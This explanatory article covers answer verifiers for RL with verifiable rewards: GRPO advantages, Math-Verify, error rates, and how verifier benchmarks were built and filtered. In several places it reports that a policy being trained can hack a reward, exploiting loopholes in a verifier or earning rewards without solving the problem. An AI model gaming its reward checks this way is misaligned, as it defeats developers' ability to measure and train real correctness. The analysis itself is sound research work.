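# Benchmarks for Model-Based Answer Verifiers in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards

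## What does an answer verifier do in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a response earns a reward when an automatic check finds it correct. Developers use it mostly for reasoning tasks in mathematics and the sciences, where each training question comes with a known reference answer. The model in training (the policy) writes a solution, an answer verifier compares it with the reference answer, and the training algorithm makes rewarded solutions more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. Programming tasks work much the same way, except that a suite of tests usually replaces the reference answer.

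The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from the training recipe for Tülu 3, an open language model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular with its reasoning model R1, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). DeepSeek's verifier for mathematics used fixed rules to compare the final answer with the reference answer. In many newer systems, the verifier is itself a language model and makes the kinds of mistakes language models make. A verifier benchmark measures those mistakes using a set of questions, reference answers and responses, with a trusted label on each response. The basic score is how often the verifier's verdict agrees with the label.

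### From a verdict to a change in the model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm for RLVR. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate.

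One step runs like this. The policy writes a group of G responses to a question. The verifier gives response i a reward r_i, which is 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response gets the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithm also clips large changes in probability and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

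Take the question "How many subsets does a set of 19 elements have?", with 524288 as the reference answer. Suppose the policy writes four responses. Response A ends in 524,288, which is right. B ends in 524,228, with one digit wrong, and C and D are further off. A verifier that makes no mistake hands out the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.433, so A gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The picture changes quickly when the verifier slips:

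| What the verifier does | Rewards (A, B, C, D) | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C and D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistake | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Also accepts B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Rejects A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects A and accepts B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

If the verifier also accepts B, training reinforces the wrong digit as strongly as the right answer, and the push towards the right answer shrinks from 1.73 to 1. The algorithm receives only the rewards, so nothing later in the step can distinguish A from B. If the verifier rejects all four responses, the model learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi note that groups in which every response has the same reward are common even with a correct verifier, and some variants of GRPO filter them out.

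The size of the group also matters. When the verifier accepts a share p of the responses, each accepted one gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). With 16 responses and a single acceptance, the advantage is +3.87, the largest the formula can produce for a group of that size. If a question is too hard for the policy and all 16 responses are wrong, a single response accepted by mistake gets this maximum advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general form of this bias, in which dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the responses hardly vary in correctness. Some variants drop the division. In the example above, A and B would then get +0.5 each, so their advantages would be smaller but still equal.

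According to a theoretical result, GRPO raises the policy's success rate above that of the model it started from. Gupta and Joshi observe that the argument holds for any reward that is either 0 or 1, so GRPO makes the policy more likely to give whatever answers the verifier accepts, whether or not they are correct.

The verifier scores too many responses for people to check its verdicts by hand. The main run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses in total. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used 256 prompts with 16 responses each, or 4,096 responses per update, over a mixture of mathematics, code and other tasks. If half the responses in a batch of that size were wrong and the verifier accepted 1% of the wrong ones, each update would include about 20 undeserved rewards.

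### What goes into the verdict

Written as a function, the verifier takes three inputs:

$$r_i = V(q, a, y_i)$$

where q is the question, a the reference answer and y_i the response. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, use this form to set verifiers apart from ordinary reward models, which score a response from the question alone.

The verifier's input includes the question because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on what was asked. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which may or may not count as the same answer depending on the question and the marking standard. Similarly, "2^19" correctly answers the subset question but not "Evaluate 2^19", although the reference answer to both is 524288.

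Developers also disagree about how much of the response to judge. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, pass only its last line to the verifier. The grading prompt in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, instructs the judge to compare the final answers first, then check the reasoning, and to mark the response wrong if any step contains an error or a contradiction. A lucky guess could earn a reward under the first scheme but should fail under the second. What counts as correct is therefore partly a design decision, and most work requires only a correct final answer.

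Verifiers fall into three kinds according to what does the comparing:

- A **rule-based checker** extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests it against the reference by string matching, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Math-Verify is a widely used example.
- A **general-purpose judge** is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in this role.
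- A **trained verifier** is a model that its developers have fine-tuned for answer verification. The xVerify models are one family, and *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents another, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Su and colleagues trained their own verifier without any human labels. They ran reinforcement learning with a 72-billion-parameter judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saved 160,000 of its verdicts, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. This saves the cost of paying human labelers, but the small model presumably learns the large one's mistakes too. Their verifier can also output a soft reward between 0 and 1, taken from the probability of the verdict token, instead of a yes or no.

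Many systems combine rules with a language model. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report from the company Prime Intellect, Math-Verify checks each mathematics answer first, and CompassVerifier-7B rechecks every answer that Math-Verify marked wrong. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions by searching, starts with rules and calls a language model when the rules are inconclusive. In both systems, the language model can accept an answer that the rules failed to match, but it never reviews one that the rules accepted. This reduces the number of correct answers rejected. However, any wrong answer the rules accept stays accepted, and the language model may accept others.

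### Judging one response against ranking two

Benchmarks for reward models are older than benchmarks for verifiers. They grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns which of two responses people prefer. Most of them measure how often the reward model gives the better of two responses to the same question a higher score. Yan and colleagues instead give the verifier one response and the reference answer, and measure how often its verdict matches the correctness label.

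A model can do well on the ranking test and still be a bad verifier. If it scores a correct response 0.9 and a wrong one 0.8, the ranking is perfect, but both responses earn a reward with a cut-off at 0.5. Ranking also produces a winner when every response in the group is wrong, even though a verifier should reward none of them.

Ranking remains useful where there is no right answer to check. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report from ByteDance, uses a verifier for questions with definite answers and a pairwise reward model for tasks such as creative writing. For open-ended tasks, *MiniMax-M1* (2025) uses a reward model that compares each response with a chosen reference answer and outputs −1 if the response is worse, 0 if it is similar and 1 if it is better. Although it uses a reference answer, this comparison is still a preference judgment, and a model that makes it accurately is not necessarily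 accurate at verification.

### False positives and false negatives

A verifier can go wrong in two directions, and one accuracy figure hides which. The numbers below are invented, for a verifier that has judged 1,000 responses, 200 of them correct:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Response is correct** (200) | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| **Response is incorrect** (800) | 40 false positives | 760 true negatives |

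The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. Subtracting both rates from one gives the Youden index J, here 0.85, which is zero when the verdict carries no information. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 180 out of 220, or 82%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, here 90%, which equals one minus the false-negative rate. Overall accuracy is 94%.

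Precision depends on how many of the responses are correct. If the same verifier, with the same two error rates, grades harder questions and only 20 of the 1,000 responses are correct, it accepts 18 correct responses and 49 incorrect ones. Precision falls to 27%, so nearly three in four rewards go to wrong answers. Precision measured on an easy test set can therefore greatly overstate the verifier's precision when training on hard questions.

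### Why laboratories moved from rules to models

DeepSeek's early reports favor rules for verifying answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) prefers rules wherever they apply because they resist manipulation, and uses a model to decide whether a response matches a free-form reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1* used only rules for reasoning tasks. The policy had to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it. According to the report, neural reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, since the policy can find outputs that score well without being good. Retraining them also takes substantial resources and complicates the pipeline.

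The worry is reasonable, but part of the evidence for it comes from reward models trained on preferences, which have no reference answer to compare against. *DeepSeek-R1* used such models for general tasks in its second stage of reinforcement learning, and limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer exposure could lead to hacking. This does not show whether a verifier with a reference answer is equally easy to fool.

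Rules can verify only some answers. Su and colleagues examined real exam questions and found that only 60.3% of mathematics questions, and 45.4% of questions across many subjects, had a single-term numerical answer that rules could verify. For the rest, a developer who uses only rules has to drop the question, rewrite it, or accept that the checker will reject correct answers. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that well-designed rules have high precision and prevent reward hacking. To avoid the false negatives of rules, it adds a second type of reward, in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores responses against a reference answer. Prime Intellect gives the same reason for its second check in *INTELLECT-3*.

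ByteDance used a model as its main verifier. This model, which *Seed1.5-Thinking* calls Seed-Verifier, reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs YES if the two answers are mathematically equivalent, even if they are written differently. *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that the verifier sometimes returned YES and sometimes NO when comparing 2^19 with 524288, and that the policy could exploit loopholes in a verifier that gives its verdict without reasoning first. ByteDance responded by training a second verifier that reasons before it decides, which takes considerable compute. It also changed some of its mathematics problems so that the answers were integers, which are easier for any verifier to check.

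The laboratories broadly agree on the strengths of rules but differ over which risk to accept. DeepSeek wanted to avoid rewards that the policy could learn to earn without solving the problem. Alibaba, ByteDance and Prime Intellect accepted some of that risk in order to reject fewer correct answers. Model-based verifiers have not fully replaced rules. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still describes simple rules and test cases as effective for tasks that are easy to verify, and uses a language model that writes out its evaluation for harder ones.

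## Why are fixed matching rules not enough?

Rule-based checkers seldom accept a wrong answer. They usually err by rejecting a right answer because the policy wrote it in a different form from the reference. How often this happens depends on the questions, how the policy writes, and settings that developers rarely report.

### How Math-Verify compares two answers

Math-Verify comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Suppose the reference answer is 0.5 and the response ends with `\boxed{\dfrac{1}{2}}`, which is one half in a box, written in the typesetting language LaTeX. The documentation of Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

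1. Extraction: the program searches the response with a series of text patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, the program tries the last match first. It keeps the first match that it can convert into mathematics, here `\dfrac{1}{2}`.
2. Normalisation: it removes units and styling commands, tidies spaces and full stops, and repairs common slips such as `\frac13`.
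3. Parsing: a grammar turns the cleaned text into an object in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. From here on the answer is a number and no longer a string of characters.
4. Comparison: the program compares the two answers as strings and then as SymPy objects. For numbers, it also checks whether the values agree to a set precision and whether their difference simplifies to zero. Here the strings differ but the values are equal, so it accepts the response.

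Extraction errors can lower scores the most. The blog post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) scored the same 4,000 Qwen3-8B responses to a standard set of mathematics problems in three ways. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the model usually put its answer in a box. A scorer that looked only for the "Answer:" line gave the model 18.55%. Looking for a box as well raised the score to 78.15%, and Math-Verify gave 96.35%. The post credits the last 18 points to symbolic comparison, which recognises that 1/2 equals 0.5 and √8 equals 2√2, while string matching treats them as different. Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, so some of those points may come from better extraction.

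Hugging Face had a similar problem on its public leaderboard. The old checker looked for the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." and extracted no answer from a response such as "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars". According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), re-scoring all 3,751 models raised their mathematics scores by 4.66 points on average. The scores of DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled.

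Math-Verify also fails to extract some answers, including LaTeX outside the usual delimiters and, in its default setup, unboxed words such as "north". This matters in training because a policy's format can drift. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* also tested Qwen3-8B after training it to write more concisely, which made it omit the box more often. Math-Verify's score for the model fell from 96.35% to 93.00%, while the simplest scorer's rose from 18.55% to 84.97%. A second pass that boxed the text after "Answer:" for Math-Verify recovered 3.23 points, so nearly all of the apparent decline came from extraction.

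Math-Verify removes units when it normalises answers. It turns "10 cm" into 10, so the answer still matches if one side omits the unit. But it also turns "3 hours" into 3 and "180 minutes" into 180, so two equal answers fail to match. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair as an example of what rules miss. Presumably, removing units also makes 10 cm match 10 m.

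Math-Verify compares the response with the reference without using the question, which makes some answers hard to judge. For example, order matters in the point (6, 3) but not in a list of solutions, and a program can guess from the notation which of the two it has. If the question asks for an angle and the reference is π/4, 45° is also correct, but Huang and colleagues show a rule-based checker rejecting it.

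### Same answers, different settings

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures how much the choice of checker and settings matters. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, using 43 transformations. Most of these preserve the meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop or replacing a fraction with an equal decimal, so any rejection is a false negative and no manual labelling is needed. Others change the answer, so any acceptance is a false positive. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four configurations: two of Math-Verify, a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project, and a reference cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical match, then SymPy.

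| Configuration | Accepted, within its intended scope | Accepted, of all 31,266 equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

The first column gives Xin's headline figures, which exclude the kinds of rewrite that a configuration is not designed to handle. For example, the string normaliser rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, but neither counts against its 95.2%. The second column uses Xin's counts to add the excluded categories back, and the normaliser no longer ranks first. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

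Many of the failures are trivial. Both Math-Verify configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. With LaTeX extraction, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, and Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings, not difficult mathematics. The share is high partly because about half of the rewrites in the test were whitespace or punctuation changes, but the LaTeX configuration also rejected 37.2% of these and only about 3% of the others.

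The audit probably makes Math-Verify look worse than it is in normal use. Xin tested the library's two extractors one at a time and describes LaTeX extraction as the default, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, the default runs both together. Xin also acknowledges that real responses don't contain these rewrites in the same proportions. The audit therefore shows that settings can change the verdict on a correct answer, but not how often this happens in training.

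It also found false positives from the cascade, which treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than 0.01%. The cascade accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more and rejected every one when the reference was smaller. The other three configurations rejected all off-by-one answers. In the previous section's subset example, a model that forgets the empty set answers 524,287 instead of 524,288. The cascade would accept that answer, along with any other number within 52 of the right one.

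A tighter tolerance would make the cascade less likely to accept wrong answers that are large whole numbers, but it would cause other errors. One benchmark question asks how long two people need to finish a job together if they would take 12 and 14 days alone. The reference answer is 6.46 and the exact answer is 84/13, which differs from the reference by about 0.02%. The cascade's tolerance is already too strict to accept the exact answer here, even though it is too loose for a large whole number. A fixed rule would need information about which references were rounded.

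### How many rejected answers are correct?

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited real responses instead of artificial rewrites. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of over 250,000 mathematics problems four times. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in reinforcement learning, rejected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer. The team counted a rejected response as correct only if two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, both judged it correct.

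By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The team checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. They did not report a similar check of the responses the two models left out, so the true share could be higher.

The 38.5% is a share of the checker's rejections. The false-negative rate is probably much lower here because it is calculated over all correct responses, including those the checker accepted. Gupta and Joshi cite a false-negative rate of 10.4% for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

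The most common cause was ordinary language in the reference or the response. One question was whether a clock that is a minute slow or one that has stopped shows the correct time more often. The reference is "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often." and the model answered "stopped". Neither better whitespace handling nor an algebra library would match these two answers. The second most common cause was formatting, such as 18.8 versus 18.8°, and the third was notation, such as an interval versus an inequality.

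These rejections deprive the policy of useful examples. Early in a training run, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong for about 50% of the questions, while the two language models did so for only 35%. For the 15% of questions that make up the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once but received zero reward for every response, so it learned nothing from them. The difference shrank later in training.

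### Asking a small model only after a rejection

Xu and colleagues' remedy is TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that, like the second check in *INTELLECT-3*, runs only on responses that the rules rejected. They fine-tuned it on 159,000 examples, half correct and half incorrect, with labels from language models. Given the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, it outputs "True" or "False".

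The team trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with GRPO, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. TinyV raised the average score over four benchmarks by 2.6 and 2.8 points, and each training step took about 6% longer. Most of the gain came from one benchmark:

| Policy | Checker | HardVerify-Math | Average of the other three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules only | 58.6 | 49.5 | 51.8 |
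| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules, then TinyV | 68.7 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules only | 62.7 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules, then TinyV | 69.1 | 56.9 | 60.0 |

HardVerify-Math is the team's own set of 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct answer. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.2 points for one policy and 1.6 for the other. Those gains may be understated, because Prime Verifier graded the three benchmarks and may have missed correct answers in forms that TinyV had rewarded. However, the team also chose training questions that had produced false negatives, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary mixture of questions. The result is good evidence that a second check helps with answers that are hard to match, but weak evidence of a general improvement in mathematics.

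Xu and colleagues did not report TinyV's false-positive rate. This matters because TinyV checks only the responses that the rules rejected, and most of those are wrong. In the audit, about 139,000 of the 226,000 rejections did not count as correct. If TinyV accepted 5% of them, it would reward about 7,000 wrong responses while recovering at most 87,000 correct ones. That would be a good tradeoff, but it gets worse on harder questions, where correct answers are rarer, and would also get worse if the policy learned which wrong answers TinyV accepts.

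### The case for keeping the rules

The best argument for rules is that they rarely reward a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues measured a precision of about 99% or more for three rule-based checkers on mathematics, with recall between 78% and 95%. Rules also need little compute. Xin ran the whole audit on CPUs, without the GPUs that language models normally need. TinyV's 6% overhead suggests that compute alone is not a strong reason to avoid a small model, though a large judge would need more.

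Rules are hard to game partly because their developers can deliberately close loopholes. If the reference is the interval (1, 2), Math-Verify by default rejects the equivalent response 1 < x < 2, because a policy asked to solve an inequality could learn to copy it from the question without solving it. Xu and colleagues list the same kind of pair, (−∞, −5) and k < −5, as a false negative. Whether the rejection is a mistake depends on whether the policy solved the problem, which the final answer alone does not show.

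Some other rejections are deliberate too. For training, Hugging Face recommends turning off the repair of malformed LaTeX so that only properly written answers earn a reward. These false negatives should become rarer as the policy learns to close its brackets or use a box, but it cannot learn to reproduce the wording of a reference answer that it never sees.

A developer who wants to use only rules can choose questions with simple answers. Xu and colleagues tried this by training two policies on 5,000 easy-to-check questions, with rewards from Prime Verifier. The policies averaged 49.2% and 56.6% across the same four benchmarks. Policies trained on the harder-to-check questions with the same rules did better, averaging 51.8% and 57.2%, even though the rules rejected some of their correct answers. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect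 of answer format, but it gives no sign that easier checking made up for the narrower choice of questions.

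## Where do the test items of verifier benchmarks come from?

Six test sets, all from 2025, supply the labelled responses used to compare verifiers. They differ in where the questions come from, which models wrote the responses and, most importantly, which responses the developers kept.

Yan and colleagues built two of the sets, VerifyBench and the harder VerifyBench-Hard. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built an unrelated benchmark that is also called VerifyBench. The other three sets come from teams that also trained a verifier. *CompassVerifier* introduces VerifierBench, *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCI-VerifyBench, and *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Verify Answer for Reasoning (VAR) dataset.

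Because the two VerifyBenches share a name, Zheng and colleagues swap them in their review of earlier work. They describe Li's as covering general, logical and mathematical reasoning, and Yan's as 4,000 expert-level science questions. The swap does not affect their results, because they credit VerifyBench-Hard, the one they test on, to the right team.

| Test set | Questions | Response models | How the developers chose items | Items | Correct / not correct | Multiple choice |
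|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench (Yan et al.) | 41 sources: general, logical and mathematical reasoning | 22 | Equal numbers per answer type and label | 2,000 | 50% / 50% | 25% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | Same sources | 18 | Five judges split three to two | 1,000 | 29% / 71% | 43% |
| VerifyBench (Li et al.) | Hand-picked mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology | 1 | No filter on responses | 3,989 | 45% / 55% | Not given |
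| VerifierBench | 14 sources: reasoning, mathematics, knowledge, science | 53 | Three judges disagreed, then one judge disagreed with itself | 2,817 | 39% / 61% | 32% |
| SCI-VerifyBench | Mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, general questions | 8 | Five judges disagreed; 30% of items are rewritten answers | 2,500 | About even | Not given |
| VAR | 24 datasets | 19 | Sampling, then artificial variations | 6,122 (test) and 6,468 (generalization) | Not given | 27% and 28% |

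A verifier's accuracy score depends partly on the benchmark's balance of labels. A verifier that rejected everything would score 50% on VerifyBench (Yan et al.), 61% on VerifierBench and 71% on VerifyBench-Hard, although its J would be zero on all three. The 61% includes 199 responses labeled "invalid", many of them truncated or endlessly repetitive.

### Broad samples

VAR is the largest of the six. Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses by having 19 models answer questions from 24 datasets, using eight kinds of prompt. Some prompts included five worked examples, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some prescribed the form of the final answer. The team divided the responses into a training set for its own xVerify models, a test set, and a generalization set. The test set uses the same 15 response models and 17 datasets as the training set. The generalization set is the fairer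 test of xVerify because it uses the other seven datasets and adds four response models that are absent from the training set.

Some of VAR's test items are artificial variations. The team renumbered multiple-choice options, added or removed distractors, replaced mathematical answers with equivalent expressions, and used over 1,000 patterns to rephrase the sentence stating the answer. This enlarged the test set from 5,194 to 6,122 items and made it more varied in form, though many of the variations, such as an extra colon before the answer, should be easier for a language model to handle than for a rule-based checker.

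For VerifyBench, Yan et al. used Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to sort questions by answer type (number, expression, multiple choice or short text), then sampled 2,000 of each. Each of 22 models answered all 8,000 questions once, producing 176,000 responses. Llama then judged the responses, and people checked four per question, two that Llama had accepted and two that it had rejected. The final set has 250 questions of each type, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

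Using both correct and incorrect responses to each question makes the scores easy to interpret, but it tends to exclude questions that nearly all the models get right or nearly all get wrong, because it is hard to get both kinds of response to them. The questions that nearly all models get wrong are important for training, because accepting a wrong answer has its largest effect there.

Li and colleagues put most of their effort into the questions. Specialists chose problems from university courses and academic competitions, and graduate-level reviewers checked them in two rounds. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, answered each question once, writing 4,553 tokens on average. The team did not filter the responses by how hard they were to judge, so in this respect the set resembles training, where a verifier judges every response from one policy. However, it tests verifiers only on QwQ-32B's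 way of writing answers.

The paper reports about 1,000 questions per subject, but its scores suggest a less even split. In the tables for complete responses, every recall figure for biology is a multiple of 1/112, and nearly every accuracy figure is a multiple of 1/249. Biology therefore probably has only 249 items, 112 of them correct. The same arithmetic gives about 997 items in physics, 876 of them correct. If these counts are right, a verifier that accepted every physics response would be 88% accurate, and the share of correct responses, 45% in the whole set, varies widely by subject.

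### Sets made of disputed responses

Most responses are easy to check, so a random sample contains many items that every reasonable verifier gets right. Human labels are also expensive. For three of the sets, people therefore labeled only the responses on which language models disagreed.

VerifyBench-Hard began with about 1.45 million responses from 18 open models. Five models judged them: Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B. Yan and colleagues kept the responses on which the judges split three to two, sampled 2,000 of these across subjects and sources, and had people label them. After removing unsuitable items, they had 1,000 responses left, 709 of them incorrect. They attribute the imbalance to larger models tending to accept wrong answers.

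Weak models wrote many of these responses. Gemma-3-1b, which has only one billion parameters, wrote 12.3%, more than any other model. The mistakes in the set may therefore differ from those made by the much stronger policies that laboratories train now.

To build VerifierBench, *CompassVerifier* collected over 1.3 million responses from 53 models and had Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters judge them without writing out any reasoning. It discarded the responses on which all three agreed, then had DeepSeek-V3 judge the rest with several prompts. Responses that received consistent verdicts went into the training pool for the CompassVerifier model, while those that received conflicting verdicts became candidates for human labelling and the test set. People labelled about 5,000 responses and found most of the disputed ones incorrect. Similar items among the incorrect responses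 were then thinned out, which left 2,817 items in total.

The items left after such a filter are hard to check, but not necessarily hard to solve. The 2024 AIME, a difficult competition whose answers are all integers, supplied only 3 items, though it had just 30 questions. GSM8K, a large set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers, supplied 14, while BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, supplied 639.

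Zheng and colleagues filtered model responses and added rewritten reference answers. They started with over 15,000 questions and 100,000 responses from eight models. For some questions, they also had language models rewrite the reference answer in other forms, such as changing 7.16 mm to 0.00716 m or 7160 μm. Five judges voted on both kinds of answer, and people labelled the disputed ones. The final set has 350 real responses and 150 rewritten answers in each of five fields.

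The rewritten answers are less reliable than those in Xin's audit of rule-based checkers. The rewriting prompts include some examples that are plainly not equivalent, such as "trace product" for a yield of 85% and "ice bath" for a temperature of 80 °C. The judges removed some bad rewrites, but doubtful ones are the most likely to cause a disagreement and reach the human labelers. The team also favored items on which the human labelers and the models disagreed, which makes the set harder but also makes it more likely to include items that the labelers got wrong.

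### What the filter does to the scores

The filter behind VerifyBench-Hard largely determines how well its five judges can do. When they split three to two, either three of them are right or two are. If the majority is right on a share m of the items, the average accuracy of the five is

$$\frac{3}{5}m + \frac{2}{5}(1 - m) = 0.4 + 0.2m$$

The judges' average score lies between 40% and 60% for any value of m, even if a person could easily label every item. A single judge can score above this range if it usually votes with a correct majority.

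In the published results, the five judges score 48.5%, 54.7%, 62.4%, 65.4% and 71.8%, an average of about 60.6%. This is slightly above the theoretical maximum, so some verdicts must have changed between the filtering and the scoring, possibly because of differences between runs or prompts. The same five judges average 91.1% on VerifyBench (Yan et al.), about 30 points higher. The filter alone would produce a gap of at least 31 points if the verdicts stayed the same, so the gap doesn't show that the items are much harder.

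A comparison with judges outside the filter makes the effect visible. Qwen2.5-72B, which was in the filter, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B, which was not, score almost the same on the ordinary set, 92.4% and 92.0%. On VerifyBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-72B falls 10 points behind. Zheng and colleagues later tested six of the same general-purpose judges on VerifyBench-Hard with a different prompt:

| Judge | In the filter? | Accuracy in Yan and colleagues | Accuracy in Zheng and colleagues | Change |
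|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 54.7% | 85.2% | +30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 62.4% | 85.2% | +22.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | No | 70.6% | 86.8% | +16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 70.9% | 84.4% | +13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 72.4% | 83.4% | +11.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | No | 84.3% | 85.9% | +1.6 |

All six judges improve with the new prompt, so it is probably better for this task. But the two judges used in the filter gain the most and reach about the same scores as the others. Llama-3.3-70B was already weaker on the ordinary set, so the filter doesn't entirely explain its low first score. The filter's effect is clearer for Qwen2.5-72B. Its score also rises to 78.5% with the *CompassVerifier* prompt, which asks for a verdict without written reasoning.

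VerifyBench-Hard is therefore partly a collection of mistakes that five particular models made with a particular prompt. It is still useful for comparing verifiers that were not used in the filtering, but it puts those five models at a disadvantage, and perhaps also closely related models that make similar mistakes. A low score for one of the five is a poor indication of how often it would be wrong on ordinary responses.

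The other two filters should have similar but weaker effects. When three judges disagree, one or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on those items should lie between 33% and 67%. The three Qwen2.5 models in the first filter for VerifierBench average 59.7% on that benchmark. The limits are approximate here because the judges could also answer "invalid" and Math-Verify's output also counted as a vote on some of the mathematics.

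For SCI-VerifyBench, any disagreement among five judges was enough for an item to pass, even a four-to-one split, so the possible range for the judges' average accuracy widens to between 20% and 80%. Their actual average is 76.0%. One of the judges is CompassVerifier-32B, a competitor of the verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained. The filter removed items that CompassVerifier-32B and the other four judges all got right, while Zheng and colleagues' verifier had no vote. Their verifier was also trained on data produced by the same procedure. Both facts favor it in a comparison on this set.

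Filtering by disagreement removes every response on which the judges agree, including those they all get wrong. A wrong answer that five different models accept could do a lot of damage in training, because switching from one of these judges to another would not help. These sets are poorly suited to finding such answers, so a developer who wanted to find them would need people to label some of the responses on which the judges agreed.

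### How much is multiple choice?

Multiple-choice answers are usually easy to compare, since the verifier only has to find the chosen option and match it with the reference. Zheng and colleagues call such items pointless in a verifier benchmark because they require no specially designed verifier. One of their sources is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, but they do not report how many of their items are multiple-choice.

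Multiple-choice questions make up between a quarter and 43% of the items in the four sets with published counts. Yan and colleagues count true-or-false questions as multiple choice. VAR also has many classification questions, such as whether a product review is positive or negative. Multiple-choice and classification questions together make up 43% of its test set and 48% of its generalization set.

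The share is highest in VerifyBench-Hard, which includes these items because large general-purpose judges disagreed about them. Some have complications, such as several correct options, but most are not difficult for a model with the right training. The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, gets 92% of them right, while Qwen2.5-72B gets only 61%.

Multiple-choice items affect the ranking on VerifyBench-Hard. CompassVerifier-32B and gpt-oss-120b both score 87.9%, but without those items gpt-oss-120b would score 84.4% and CompassVerifier-32B 82.1%. For a developer who trains on questions with free-form answers, the scores without multiple-choice items, or separate scores for each answer type, are more relevant.

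### What the sets leave out

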